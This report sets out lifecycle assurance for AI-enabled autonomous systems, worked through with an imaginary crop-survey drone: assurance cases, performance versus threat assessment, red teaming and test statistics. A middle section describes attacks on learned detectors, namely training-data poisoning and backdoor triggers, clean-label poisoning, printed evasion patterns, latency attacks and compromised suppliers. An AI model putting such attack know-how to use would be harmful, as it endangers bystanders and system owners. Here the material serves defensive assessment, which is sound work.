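# Assurance of AI-enabled autonomous systems, from concept to disposal

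## Assurance, autonomy and the stages of a system's life

Assurance is the process of building and maintaining justified confidence, throughout a system's life, that it works with acceptable risk. Engineers have long practised it on airliners, railway signals and medical devices. Assurance is harder for AI-enabled autonomous systems, which are machines, such as driverless vehicles, uncrewed aircraft and some weapons, that act without continuous human control and depend on AI components for some functions. These components are usually machine-learned, meaning that they get their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. One proposal is that independent assessors should examine such machines at every stage of their lives to determine how well and safely they do their task (performance assessment) and who might attack or exploit them, and how (threat assessment).

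The terms are easier to define with an imaginary example, a small uncrewed aircraft that photographs crops for a survey company from about ten metres above the ground. A learned vision component detects people and obstacles so that the aircraft can keep clear of them.

### What assurance is, and what it is not

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes assurance as a compelling case that a system or algorithm is trustworthy. In *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023), MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, adds that assurance lasts the whole life cycle and gives "justified confidence" that an AI system can operate effectively at a level of risk acceptable to its stakeholders.

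A year later, *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) reworded MITRE's definition as a process for "discovering, assessing, and managing risk" and dropped the phrase about confidence. The omission matters to anyone outside the company making the system, because a maker can manage its risks diligently and still leave a buyer with nothing to check. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, keep both ideas in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They define "assurance" as the grounds for sufficient confidence and the "AI assurance process" as the work that establishes and maintains those grounds.

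*The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed roughly 50 documents on AI assurance and found many conflicting definitions and some terms that were never defined. Its own map of the field lists 66 specific needs under 11 headings, from accuracy to consent.

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation contribute to assurance but are not the same as it. In Dstl's usage, a test checks one function against a pass-or-fail criterion, such as whether the vision component reports a standing adult at 80 metres in daylight. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. Verification checks the system against its specification, and validation checks it against what the user needs. If the specification requires the aircraft to find 95 of every 100 standing adults and it does, it passes verification. It could still fail validation,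 because farm workers also crouch, kneel and lie under machinery.

Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets stated rules. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists support for certification among the benefits of a good assurance argument. But a certificate records a judgement about one version of a system on one date, and assurance has to continue after that date.

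Nor is assurance a guarantee. Dstl is blunt about this: it promises neither trustworthiness nor complete safety. Kapusta and colleagues write of "unacceptable risk" for the same reason, since no system is entirely free of risk. (Insurance is something else again. It pays out after the harm, and does nothing to show that the harm is unlikely.)

How much assurance a system needs depends on how likely it is to fail, how bad a failure would be, and how much people use it. Dstl says a handful of machines that fly briefly may need far less evidence than thousands that fly for years. Gathering evidence costs money, and a useful machine sits idle in the meantime. Dstl says the question of how much evidence is enough remains unanswered.

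### Autonomy and AI

An autonomous system senses, decides and acts toward a goal without continuous human control. The Department of Defense uses a line from an earlier acquisition guide to distinguish autonomy, which is the delegation of a task to a machine, from AI, which is one means of doing the task. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

AI and autonomy can occur separately. An aircraft that chooses its own route by simple hand-written rules, and returns home when its battery runs low, is autonomous even if it uses no machine learning. A program that marks diseased plants in photographs for an agronomist to check the next morning uses AI but controls nothing. Much of the AI that MITRE discusses is of this kind, working inside larger software or helping a person do a job.

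The usage of "autonomy" and "AI" is not settled. Dstl includes AI in its definition of autonomy, so it would class the rule-following aircraft as merely automated. The Department of Defense says that an autonomous system need not use machine learning, but it also counts complex hand-written rules as a kind of AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Autonomy?* defines autonomy as machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence, which is almost exactly how the Pentagon guidebook defines AI. The UK MoD has abandoned a single definition of AI for all its applications, according to its *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*.

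I would not dwell on the wording if it did not change what assessors measure.

The Department of Defense wants testers to judge an AI component by its performance, such as the share of people it finds, and an autonomous system, including its hardware and human users, by its effectiveness on a mission. The department compares this to how engineers test an aircraft's flight controls, first separately and then in flight as part of the whole aircraft.

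Autonomy is also a matter of degree, and the University of Queensland's law school notes that a thing can be autonomous only from someone or something else. Engineers therefore describe a human as "in the loop", approving each decision, "on the loop", watching and stepping in when necessary, or "out of the loop". The same machine can operate in all three ways in a single afternoon.

### The survey aircraft

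The aircraft has five parts that matter here:

- The sensors are a forward camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, and instruments for height and motion.
- The learned detector takes each camera image and reports where it finds people, wires, trees and vehicles, with a score for each.
- The planner combines those reports with a map and the battery level and picks a path. Its rules are hand-written.
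- The flight controller turns the path into motor commands, using conventional control software.
- The operator link is a radio connection through which a person on the ground starts the flight, watches its progress and can order a landing. That person does not steer.

Only the detector is machine-learned, but that is enough to make the aircraft AI-enabled and to put the rest of the system at risk. If the detector misses a farm worker, the planner will send the aircraft straight at her and the flight controller will follow that path precisely, even though both meet their specifications. Drawing on safety-critical software, MITRE similarly concludes that accidents in complex systems come much more often from components interacting badly than from one component failing.

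The missed farm worker might have mattered less with a pilot at the controls, because a pilot who sees a person ahead turns away, whatever the software reports. The Department of Defense describes the human operator as an independent layer of safety, and argues that removing this layer shifts a great deal of responsibility from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Operators spend years learning to notice and avoid danger, and much of what they know isn't in any specification because everyone could rely on them to infer it. Someone now has to write that knowledge down, build it into the machine and check that it works. The person on the operator link keeps some duties, such as choosing the field and the time. But at ten metres a second she may have only a few seconds to see a problem and react, and Dstl warns against any design whose safety depends on superhuman effort from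 its users. Dstl also notes that moral and legal responsibility are harder to trace when a machine causes harm that its supervisor never intended.

### A small assurance case

An assurance case is a documented argument that links claims about a system, in a stated context, to the evidence for them. A real one can run to many claims, each split into narrower claims until they are specific enough for evidence to support. The aircraft's case, with invented figures, might begin with a single claim:

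| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On a survey flight the aircraft stays at least 30 metres from every bystander. |
| Context | Daylight, dry weather, light wind, open fields with low crops, a top speed of 10 metres per second, and one named version of the detector. |
| Argument | The detector finds people at 80 metres or more. Detector and planner together take at most one second to respond, which uses up 10 metres. Stopping takes at most 25 more. The aircraft therefore halts at least 45 metres away. |
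| Evidence 1 | An outside team flew the aircraft at upright dummies 300 times in these conditions. It never came within 30 metres. |
| Evidence 2 | The maker has sold other survey aircraft for eight years with no reported injury. |

The context sets out the aircraft's operating envelope, which is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work and evidence shows that it does. If the makers intend the aircraft to fly at dusk but nobody has tested it at dusk, then dusk is outside the envelope.

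The flight trials are good evidence, but they can't rule out a low failure rate. After 300 independent trials without a failure, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the company's fleet meets 5,000 bystanders a year, there could still be as many as 50 breaches a year. The calculation holds only if real encounters resemble the trials.

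The maker's sales record is the weak piece of evidence. Dstl says a supplier's track record gives limited assurance and can be a useful part of a wider argument. This record concerns other aircraft, perhaps with other detectors over other ground, and its lack of reported injuries does not account for unreported near misses. It is what Dstl calls process-based evidence, which concerns how the maker works, whereas the trials provide product-based evidence about the aircraft itself.

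A case also needs someone to try to refute it. Dstl advises looking for negative evidence by trying to make the system misbehave, and suspects that anyone who finds none has not looked hard enough. The dummies all stood upright, but suppose the detector notices a crouching worker only at 60 metres. The aircraft still needs 35 metres to react and stop, so it halts 25 metres away and the claim is false. The claim could also fail if the computer were slow, because the aircraft covers the argument's 15-metre margin in a second and a half. Practitioners call such an objection a defeater. The maker can answer the one about crouching workers by retraining the detector, lowering the speed, or narrowing the context to exclude fields where people crouch.

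Narrowing the system's scope is the easy answer, but it can make the claim less meaningful. The top-level claim that Kapusta and colleagues prescribe holds only while the system is "operating within its defined scope", so it protects nobody if the aircraft leaves that scope unnoticed. MITRE therefore suggests that a case for a machine-learning system should identify ways to detect and alert people to incoming data that no longer fit its assumptions. Dstl wants similar checks on the operating environment, along with a safe response, but concedes that this may be difficult for machines meant to work in loosely defined surroundings.

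### The stages of a system's life

Evidence of this kind comes from different people at different times. Seven stages cover them:

- Concept: a future user or maker decides what the system is for, where it will work and which risks are tolerable.
- Architecture: engineers divide the work among components and people, and settle which of them can overrule which.
- Development: the makers build the components, train the learned ones, join them together and test the result.
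- Acquisition: a buyer compares offers, agrees a contract and accepts or refuses the product.
- Fielding: the system reaches its users, who set it up, learn to run it and clear it for real work.
- Operation: people use, maintain, repair and update it.
- Disposal: the owner withdraws the system and deals with the hardware, the data and the learned model that remain.

Other sources divide a system's life into different stages. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses three phases, which are development, acquisition and sustainment. Kapusta and colleagues take a longer list from an American military safety standard, with separate entries for testing and production. *Principles into Practice*, a British training aid produced with Dstl, continues through to decommissioning and notes that different digital systems may need different life cycles.

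A list of stages should not imply that they follow a strict sequence. The Department of Defense wants its testers to replace discrete, consecutive test stages with overlapping ones, partly because software changes much faster than the hardware it runs on. For example, operation and development may overlap when engineers retrain the detector to recognise people in tall crops while the first survey aircraft are flying. The new version must then be accepted and fielded in its own right. Robbins and colleagues therefore let developers restart the assurance process in any phase, whenever the intended level of assurance requires it.

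Buyers also enter at different stages. A ministry that commissions the aircraft can join at the concept stage, say which fields and seasons it has in mind, and ask for test access before anyone has fixed the design. A survey company that orders the finished product from a catalogue enters at acquisition. By then someone else has settled the concept and the architecture, possibly for different terrain, and Dstl cautions that a vehicle designed for American interstates should not be expected to do well on British country roads. How much the company can learn about the earlier stages depends on which records the maker kept and is willing to share. The company still has to go through its own concept stage, because only it knows where it plans to fly.

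## Performance assessment and threat assessment

A company that buys the survey aircraft will want to know how often the detector is likely to miss a person over an ordinary season. Performance assessment estimates this by sampling the conditions that the aircraft can expect to meet. The company should also want to know how someone could deliberately make the detector miss a person. This requires threat assessment, because an opponent chooses a condition that makes the detector fail rather than leaving the conditions to chance.

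A performance assessor tries to test the system in each condition about as often as that condition occurs in use, so that the result is a rate that applies to use. For learned components, the Department of Defense recommends measures such as recall, precision and latency. If the component detects people, recall is the share of the people present that it finds, and an aircraft with poor recall flies at farm workers it has missed. Precision is the share of its reports that are people, and poor precision makes the aircraft stop for other objects, such as scarecrows. Latency is the time the detector takes to answer.

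These figures mean little if the maker has tuned the detector to the test. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the Department of Defense's operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, therefore calls for independent test data that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The test data should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs as well as typical ones.

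To assess threats, Sheh, Geappen and Harriss ask in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* what needs protecting, from whom, and what the damage might be. The survey company needs to protect bystanders and its aircraft, but also its photographs, reputation and office network. Its potential attackers are more varied than a company doing routine work might expect. Sheh and colleagues point to extortionists who will lock up anyone's data for a ransom, activists who want publicity, and people who enjoy disruption. Some attackers may target the aircraft only because it is the least protected device on the network.

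Sources differ on where to draw the line between performance and threat. The Department of Defense separates a system's effectiveness from its survivability in its operational testing manual, yet it also wants testers to track a model's performance under adversarial attack. MITRE counts people who exploit a weakness by accident among its "threat actors", but in this report a threat always involves someone acting on purpose.

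### Weaknesses, red teams and dangerous machines

Vulnerability testing looks for weaknesses, such as an operator link that accepts commands from any radio. It does not establish who would use the weakness or how much harm would follow, which is why MITRE treats vulnerability, threat and risk separately. The cheapest kind is an automatic scan that compares installed software with a list of known flaws. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) requires such scans but describes them as only one element of risk management. A scan would not reveal that the detector overlooks people in a certain striped jacket, because lists of software flaws do not include errors of that kind.

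In red teaming, people play the opponent and try to make the system fail. The Department of Defense wants dedicated red teams to keep doing this after a system reaches its users. Their findings are evidence for a threat assessment, but they can't replace it. A successful attack shows that the attack is possible, not that anyone is likely to try it, and an attack may fail only because the team ran out of time. Much of a threat assessment can also be done on paper, before there is a system to attack.

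"The AI threat" often refers to the danger that the system itself poses to others, which is a separate question. MITRE distinguishes between attacks on an AI component, people using AI to do harm, and AI that pursues harmful goals of its own. If low sun blinds the camera and the aircraft hits a farm worker, no opponent is involved. This is a safety problem, and performance assessment supplies much of the evidence about it. If a thief takes over the operator link and flies the aircraft at her, the injury may be identical, but the case belongs in the threat assessment.

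### What one opponent does to the failure rate

Suppose that the detector misses a person on 1 flight in 1,000 in ordinary use, and that the maker has flown the thousands of flights needed to support that figure. Suppose also that an opponent has discovered a printed pattern that reliably hides a person from the detector, and can put it in the aircraft's path on 1 percent of flights. (All these figures are invented.) The overall rate is then

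(share of ordinary flights × ordinary failure rate) + (share of attacked flights × success rate of the attack)

which comes to (0.99 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 1) = 0.01099, or about 1.1 percent. That is eleven times the tested rate. Over 10,000 flights the company would expect about 110 misses instead of 10.

The performance test correctly measured how often the failing pattern occurs by chance, which is hardly ever. An opponent needs only one such pattern and can use it repeatedly.

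If the maker halved the ordinary failure rate, the total failure rate would fall only from 1.10 to 1.05 percent, because the attack causes nearly all failures. Making the pattern work half the time instead of every time would reduce the total to about 0.6 percent.

The least certain number here is the 1 percent of flights assumed to be attacked. Flight trials cannot measure it, because it depends on who might want to hide a person from a crop survey, what the pattern costs to print, and whether instructions for making it spread. If 1 flight in 10,000 were attacked, the overall rate would be 0.11 percent, close to the tested rate. A good threat assessment would give a range and explain what could change it, including opponents who adapt once the aircraft is in service. Even the range could understate the harm, because an opponent can choose the flight on which a miss does the most damage,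 whereas ordinary misses happen on all sorts of flights, many of them with the person well off to one side.

### Threats to a learned system

Conventional aircraft also face jammed radios and dishonest suppliers. A learned component gives attackers more ways to interfere, because its behaviour comes from data they may be able to influence.

| Threat | When it enters | Possible effect on the aircraft | What an assessor looks for |
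|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | Development, and any later retraining | The detector learns to ignore people who stand beside a certain marking | The origin of each batch of images, and who could have altered it |
| Deceptive inputs | Operation | A printed pattern hides a person from the detector | The miss rate when skilled testers choose the images |
| Compromised suppliers | Architecture to acquisition, and later updates | A bought-in model or chip contains hidden functions | A list of components and their sources, and proof that the delivered files are the tested ones |
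| Interference with sensors or links | Operation, through weaknesses left at the architecture stage | The aircraft mistakes its position or never receives an order to land | Its behaviour when a signal disappears or contradicts other sensors |

Corrupted training data is the hardest of these to catch with a performance test. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls it poisoning. In one form, a backdoor, the opponent adds a chosen pattern to some of the training examples and later shows the model the same pattern to trigger a mistake. A backdoored detector can score well on ordinary images because they don't contain the trigger. Rechecking the labels may not help either, because the taxonomy also describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the opponent has no control over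 the labels and corrupts only the examples themselves.

Deceptive inputs, or evasion attacks, need no access to the training data. The opponent alters the inputs to a trained model, often too slightly for a person to notice. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images caused vision systems to misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles to swerve towards oncoming traffic.

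How well such attacks work depends on what the opponent knows. In a "white-box" attack, the opponent has full knowledge of the model and its training data. In a "black-box" attack, they have little or none and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but defend studying them as a way to test a system against the worst case. For the aircraft, it would be sensible to report what a former employee with the design files could do, as well as what a stranger could do after buying one aircraft and experimenting with it. Most people would find the aircraft harder to attack than the white-box result suggests, but the black-box result would understate the risk if the files leaked.

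An attack can also succeed without making the detector give a wrong answer. Vassilev and colleagues describe "energy-latency" attacks, which make a model run more slowly or use more power. An input that delayed the detector by two seconds would more than use up the 15-metre margin in the aircraft's assurance case, even if its answer was right. Other attacks extract private information, such as whether a particular photograph was in the training data.

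Compromised suppliers are difficult to assess because buyers often can't tell what they have bought. Sheh and colleagues warn that even the vendor who deals with the customer may not fully know what AI the product contains. They also note that a small uncrewed aircraft carries several computers, for jobs such as running the motors and managing the battery, and that an organisation's usual security software can't manage most of them. Each runs software that an update could improve or worsen.

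Interference with sensors and links is the most familiar of the four threats, but its effects on a survey aircraft can be subtle. Sheh and colleagues give the example of false satellite-navigation signals that make the aircraft record its data in the wrong place. The aircraft does not crash, but the farmer then sprays the healthy field and leaves the diseased one untreated.

Defences exist against all these attacks, but none is a complete solution. Much of modern cryptography has formal proofs of security under stated conditions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning methods, and some theoretical results limit what the common defences can achieve. Engineers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and new attacks may defeat them.

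### How the Pentagon handles them

The Department of Defense's July 2025 cybersecurity guide groups threats by the stage at which they arise. For design, it lists compromised suppliers of hardware, data, software or models. For development, it lists poisoning, unauthorised access, bad configuration and the theft of training data to build a substitute model. For deployed systems, it has 23 entries, including evasion, denial of service and stolen intellectual property. Much of this comes from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks that have been demonstrated or observed in the real world.

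The guide pairs these threats with security controls, most of which govern who can access or change the system's software, data and networks. These controls are well suited to poisoning and tampering but do little against someone who lays a printed sheet in a field, because that person never accesses the network. The department adds that using trusted suppliers is not enough, and that testers should also try the AI in a realistic contested setting. It presents its tables as a starting point, not a complete analysis.

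The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, published two months later, covers realistic opponents more fully. The department expects most of its autonomous systems to have weaknesses in their networks or their AI, and notes that there may be no operator present to see that something looks wrong. One of its remedies is adversarial testing, in which testers use simulated opponents to probe the system, work out the consequences of a successful attack, and check each layer of defence. They repeat the exercise as they learn more. To test the survey aircraft, they might set out patterned sheets, feed the navigation receiver a false position on a closed range, and cut the operator link in mid-flight. They need to record whether the aircraft still stopped 30 metres from the dummy, which matters more than whether the detector made a mistake.

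The department admits that the assumptions behind a simulated adversary "may not fully represent real-world threats". It explains in another chapter that this is because realistic data on how opponents will behave in a future conflict do not exist, and because hostile states try to conceal their plans and mislead observers. It also concedes that there are few proven techniques for testing these weaknesses.

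If a simulated opponent defeats the aircraft, it has exposed a real weakness, however artificial the opponent. A win for the aircraft shows only that it resisted those particular attacks, by those people, in the time they had. That result can support a narrow claim in an assurance case, but it doesn't give a real-world failure rate. A crop surveyor may be better placed than an army to run realistic tests, because a trespasser with a printer is easier to imitate than a foreign military. The tests also cost money, and the department notes that repeated attacks wear out equipment and may require extra systems.

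### Fog, smoke and costly defences

Natural fog belongs in the performance assessment and deliberate smoke in the threat assessment, although both can produce the same grey image. The detector responds to that image in the same way whatever the cause, so one set of trials can measure how its recall falls with visibility. The assessments are separate because fog and smoke differ in how often they occur and when. Weather records show how many foggy mornings a district has, and the timing of fog does not depend on the aircraft, whereas someone with a smoke canister can wait for the aircraft to arrive before using it.

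Smoke sometimes belongs in performance assessment rather than threat assessment. A neighbour who burns stubble every autumn makes smoke on purpose, but not because of the aircraft, so an assessor can count the burning days and include them in the performance sample. The same goes for a lorry driver who jams satellite navigation to hide from his employer and happens to pass the field. A useful test for whether a condition belongs in threat assessment is whether it would become more common, or better timed, because someone wanted the aircraft to fail. Past frequency is a poor guide to conditions that meet this test.

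The Department of Defense's cybersecurity guide does not separate natural failures from attacks. Its list of threats to deployed models includes bias and gradual loss of accuracy as well as poisoning. A single list is practical for a security team that has to keep the system running, but it becomes misleading when someone tries to assign probabilities to the entries, because attacks, unlike natural failures, may have no record of past occurrences on which to base an estimate.

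A defence that lowers ordinary performance is a harder case. Vassilev and colleagues name trade-offs between the qualities people want from AI as one of the main difficulties in their field. Training a detector to resist deceptive images, for example, can make it worse on ordinary ones. Suppose that such training doubles the ordinary failure rate, from 1 flight in 1,000 to 2, but cuts the success rate of the printed pattern from 100 percent to 20. If the opponent attacks 1 percent of flights, the overall failure rate falls from 1.1 percent to about 0.4. If nobody attacks, the training doubles the failure rate and brings no benefit. The two versions fail equally often when the opponent attacks about 1 flight in 800.

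A performance assessor working alone would reject the hardened detector and a threat assessor working alone would approve it, though both would have measured correctly. The choice depends on whether attacks are likely to be more or less common than 1 in 800, and on whether an attacked flight causes worse harm than an ordinary miss. The department's cybersecurity guide deals with a simpler version of the problem by requiring teams to retest a model's performance after hardening it.

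### One team or two

That example and the cost of test flights are both good arguments for a shared team, since both assessments need the same aircraft, instruments and knowledge of the design. The Department of Defense also recommends a form of hazard analysis that can cover safety and security together. Analysts map which parts of a system control which others, then look for commands that would be harmful if they came at the wrong time or not at all. For example, an order to land that never arrives is dangerous whether a hill or a jammer blocked it.

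The department reports that analysts used the method on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had passed its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, they found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The reported findings concern control inputs, flight limits and handovers between human and machine. They show that the method finds dangerous interactions that other reviews miss, but not that a joint team is better at anticipating attackers.

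Using separate teams for performance and threat assessment has advantages. Performance testers need statistics, a representative sample and a fixed version of the software, while attackers need ingenuity and permission to ignore the test plan. Combining their results would spoil both. If 50 hand-picked attacks are included in a sample of 1,000 flights, the failure rate measures neither how reliable the system is in ordinary use nor how well it withstands an opponent. Threat assessment may also draw on secret intelligence that most performance testers are not cleared to see.

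The Pentagon separates performance assessment from threat assessment in some documents but not in others. Its cybersecurity guide leaves performance expectations to other guidance. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that cyber testing also has its own manual. However, the 2024 operational testing manual puts effectiveness and survivability under the same test organisations. The official who authorises a system for use is, in the Department of Defense's words, "not responsible for model performance", but should consider performance figures when deciding what risk to accept.

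For the survey aircraft, it would probably be better to have two small groups that test separately and report to one person. They should share a description of the system and tell each other about every failure they find, because a performance tester's odd result on a striped jacket may reveal a weakness that an attacker could use. They should keep their figures separate until someone has to decide whether the aircraft may fly. That person needs both sets of figures and the assumed rate of attack, which should be written down so that others can challenge it.

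## The argument for assessing at every stage

By the time someone decides whether the survey aircraft may fly, other people have chosen its sensors, its top speed, the fields it is meant for and the images that trained its detector. An assessor who starts then can criticise those choices but can seldom change them. Several defence organisations therefore want assessment to begin before design work and continue until the owner retires the machine.

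In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* (2025), the retired American general Jack Shanahan urged the Pentagon to adopt a single framework for AI-enabled autonomous systems, from the legal and ethical questions that arise before development to the decision to reuse or retire a system. He wants this for military advantage as much as for safety. Ward and colleagues at MITRE list freedom from vulnerabilities "across the entire lifecycle" among the generally accepted goals of AI assurance. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (2025), Pomales and Charnetzki, MITRE staff who support the Pentagon's test office, urge the Pentagon to start testing at the beginning of the life cycle and stop treating it as a single event. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes this as extending testing "left" into early development and "right"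 into the years after fielding.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It declines to list which AI systems are acceptable, holding that compliance depends on how a system does its job and that choices at any point in its life could make the same concept succeed or fail. There is also an international commitment, at least on paper. The US Department of Defense reports that 58 countries have endorsed a 2023 declaration calling for rigorous testing of military AI throughout its life. Russia, China and India have not endorsed it.

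Most of these people work in or near defence ministries, and they argue from engineering experience more than from comparisons between programmes. Leaving aside who should do the assessing, their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Faults and weaknesses enter at every stage of a system's life.
2. No test at the end of development can find them all.
3. Some choices are costly or impossible to reverse by the time of that test.
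4. The conditions of use change after approval.

If all four hold, assessors should examine each stage's decisions while people can still change them, and keep assessing the system once it is in service. The conclusion also depends on an early assessment being able to find the fault at a reasonable cost, which its supporters tend to take for granted.

It is easy to think of a fault for each stage of the survey aircraft's life that a final flight test could miss:

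| Stage | A possible fault | Why the final test could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The maker assumes that fields will be empty | The testers plan their trials on the same assumption |
| Architecture | The planner shares a computer with the maintenance software | The planner slows down only if a maintenance job starts in mid-flight |
| Development | Hardly any training images show people kneeling | The dummies stand upright |
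| Acquisition | The buyer accepts a newer version of the detector | The testers flew the older one |
| Fielding | A technician mounts the camera at the wrong angle | The test aircraft had a correctly mounted camera |
| Operation | Dust scratches the lens over a season | The test aircraft had a new lens |
| Disposal | The company sells an old aircraft with farm photographs still on it | Nobody checks for this in a flight test |

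The table cannot show how many faults enter at each stage, which an assessor with a limited budget would want to know. The Department of Defense notes that people often blame project failures on poor requirements management. If they are right, many faults enter at the stages near the top of the table.

### What concept and architecture settle

The operating envelope comes first because the choice of sensors, training images and tests depends on it. It is hard to define because, as the department points out, nobody writing requirements for an autonomous system can fully know what it will encounter. The department gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If they spell everything out, they may require the arm both to grasp the tool and never to touch an object, and any list of objects to avoid will be incomplete. If they delete every requirement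 that seems too vague to test, the designer has almost nothing to work from. The department wants people who understand how to test autonomy to help write the requirements, but admits that testers have often had little part in writing them for traditional systems.

Most requirements state what a system must do. *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026), a US Naval Postgraduate School study, argues that learned systems also need "negative requirements", which state what the system must not do under any conditions. Engineers cannot predict everything a learned system will do, but they can name some outcomes that are always unacceptable. The study found that safety analyses and policies often imply such prohibitions, but programmes rarely write them as formal requirements.

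They would derive each prohibition from a known hazard or policy, link it to the part of the design that enforces it, and retest it after every update. A separate piece of software, which they call a sidecar container, would enforce the prohibitions and keep them constant while developers changed the mission software beside it.

In their qualitative study, Fasano and Silva built their framework from literature, official guidance and case analyses, and applied it on paper to a representative undersea programme, so whether a sidecar would work at sea is still unknown. On the survey aircraft, a sidecar that relies on the detector to locate people cannot enforce an obvious prohibition such as "never come within 30 metres of a person" when the detector misses someone, but it can enforce "never exceed 10 metres per second" because the aircraft has other instruments for measuring its speed. Someone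 has to convert the prohibitions people care about into ones the machine can check, and the concept stage is the cheapest time to discover that a conversion needs another sensor.

Prohibitions can also conflict. Suppose the aircraft must never land outside its field and must never stay in the air with a nearly empty battery. If a headwind holds it over the neighbour's land until the battery is nearly empty, every available action breaks a rule, unless someone decided beforehand which rule takes priority.

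The architecture then determines which software can affect which. The Department of Defense recommends "code isolation", keeping safety-critical software, such as flight control, apart from the rest so that a fault in one part cannot spread. Testers can then examine changes to the critical part thoroughly and other changes lightly, which saves money for as long as the system lasts. But isolation needs a modular design and costs more at the start. The department also warns that modular designs can hide dependencies between components and make failures harder to trace. On the survey aircraft, the safety-critical part must include the frequently updated detector as well as the flight controller, because the planner depends on the detector to avoid people.

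Architects also decide what later assessors will be able to find out. The department wants designs with built-in hooks through which testers can record the system's internal workings. But recording adds weight and uses memory and radio capacity, all of which are limited on a small aircraft, so the architects might store only the detector's reports and not the images. When the detector misses a person, it reports nothing, so without the images an assessor couldn't tell the log of a near miss from the log of a flight over an empty field.

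### A field that was supposed to be empty

Suppose the maker writes at the concept stage that fields will be empty of people during surveys, because farmers will clear them first. This is reasonable for wheat in May. The architects decide one ordinary camera is enough and leave out a thermal camera, which might have detected a person among leaves. The developers collect few images of people and almost none of people kneeling. The testers, who work from the same specification, put out upright dummies to represent occasional visitors, and the aircraft stops in time on every flight.

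A survey company then buys the aircraft for vegetable farms. Pickers work in the rows all summer, and farmers will not send forty people home for a survey. One picker is kneeling, half hidden by leaves, and the detector does not report her until the aircraft is 30 metres away. At 10 metres per second, the aircraft needs 35 metres to react and stop. It passes over her head and stops 5 metres beyond her.

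Slowing down would help, but not enough. At half the speed, the aircraft needs 5 metres to react and about 6 to stop, because braking distance falls with the square of the speed. It would stop about 19 metres from her, which still breaks the claim that it stays at least 30 metres from every bystander. No speed can satisfy that claim if the aircraft is only 30 metres away when it detects her. The survey would also take about twice as long. Retraining the detector might help if the camera's images show enough of the picker to recognise. Otherwise, the maker must add a sensor to every aircraft it has sold, or forbid flights over fields with workers in them and lose its new customers.

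Everyone after the concept stage did competent work. The final test could not expose the mistake because its designers had inherited the same mistake. One visit to a vegetable farm in July would have revealed it, although an assessor at the concept stage might have shared the maker's assumption and never gone. It is easier to do a poor concept review than a poor flight test, because a review involves no aircraft that could crash and expose a mistake.

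### Three thousand clean flights

Testers who know exactly what to look for still face a limit that comes from arithmetic. The aircraft's assurance case used 300 clean trials to support a failure rate below about 1 percent. To see why, suppose that each flight fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* flights all succeed is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants the failure rate at which a clean run would still happen 5 percent of the time, and so solves

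(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate is no higher than that. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 flights therefore needs about 3,000 flights without a failure. At 20 flights a day, the trials would take 150 days.

The aircraft must also be much more reliable than the maker claims to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 1,000 flights has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has about a 74 percent chance. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 flights to support the same claim.

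Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have needed to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would have taken a hundred cars, travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. Driverless fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars, but makers of a new kind of machine usually start with only a few.

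The calculation assumes that test flights resemble real ones. The Department of Defense lists ten weather factors, from temperature to the angle of the sun, as well as terrain, traffic, opponents and friendly forces. It estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. Only thirty yes-or-no conditions give about a billion combinations, and forty give about a trillion.

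Most of these combinations make no practical difference, since the aircraft probably flies over barley at 14 degrees much as it does at 15. Testers can design trials that cover many conditions at once, vary the conditions automatically in simulation, and concentrate on the edges of the operating envelope. The department recommends such methods but notes that a learned component may have no physical model that would predict its outputs, so testers can't be sure which differences are harmless. A million simulated flights without a failure would show that failures are very rare in the simulator, but how well that result applies to the aircraft depends on how closely the simulated leaves resemble real ones.

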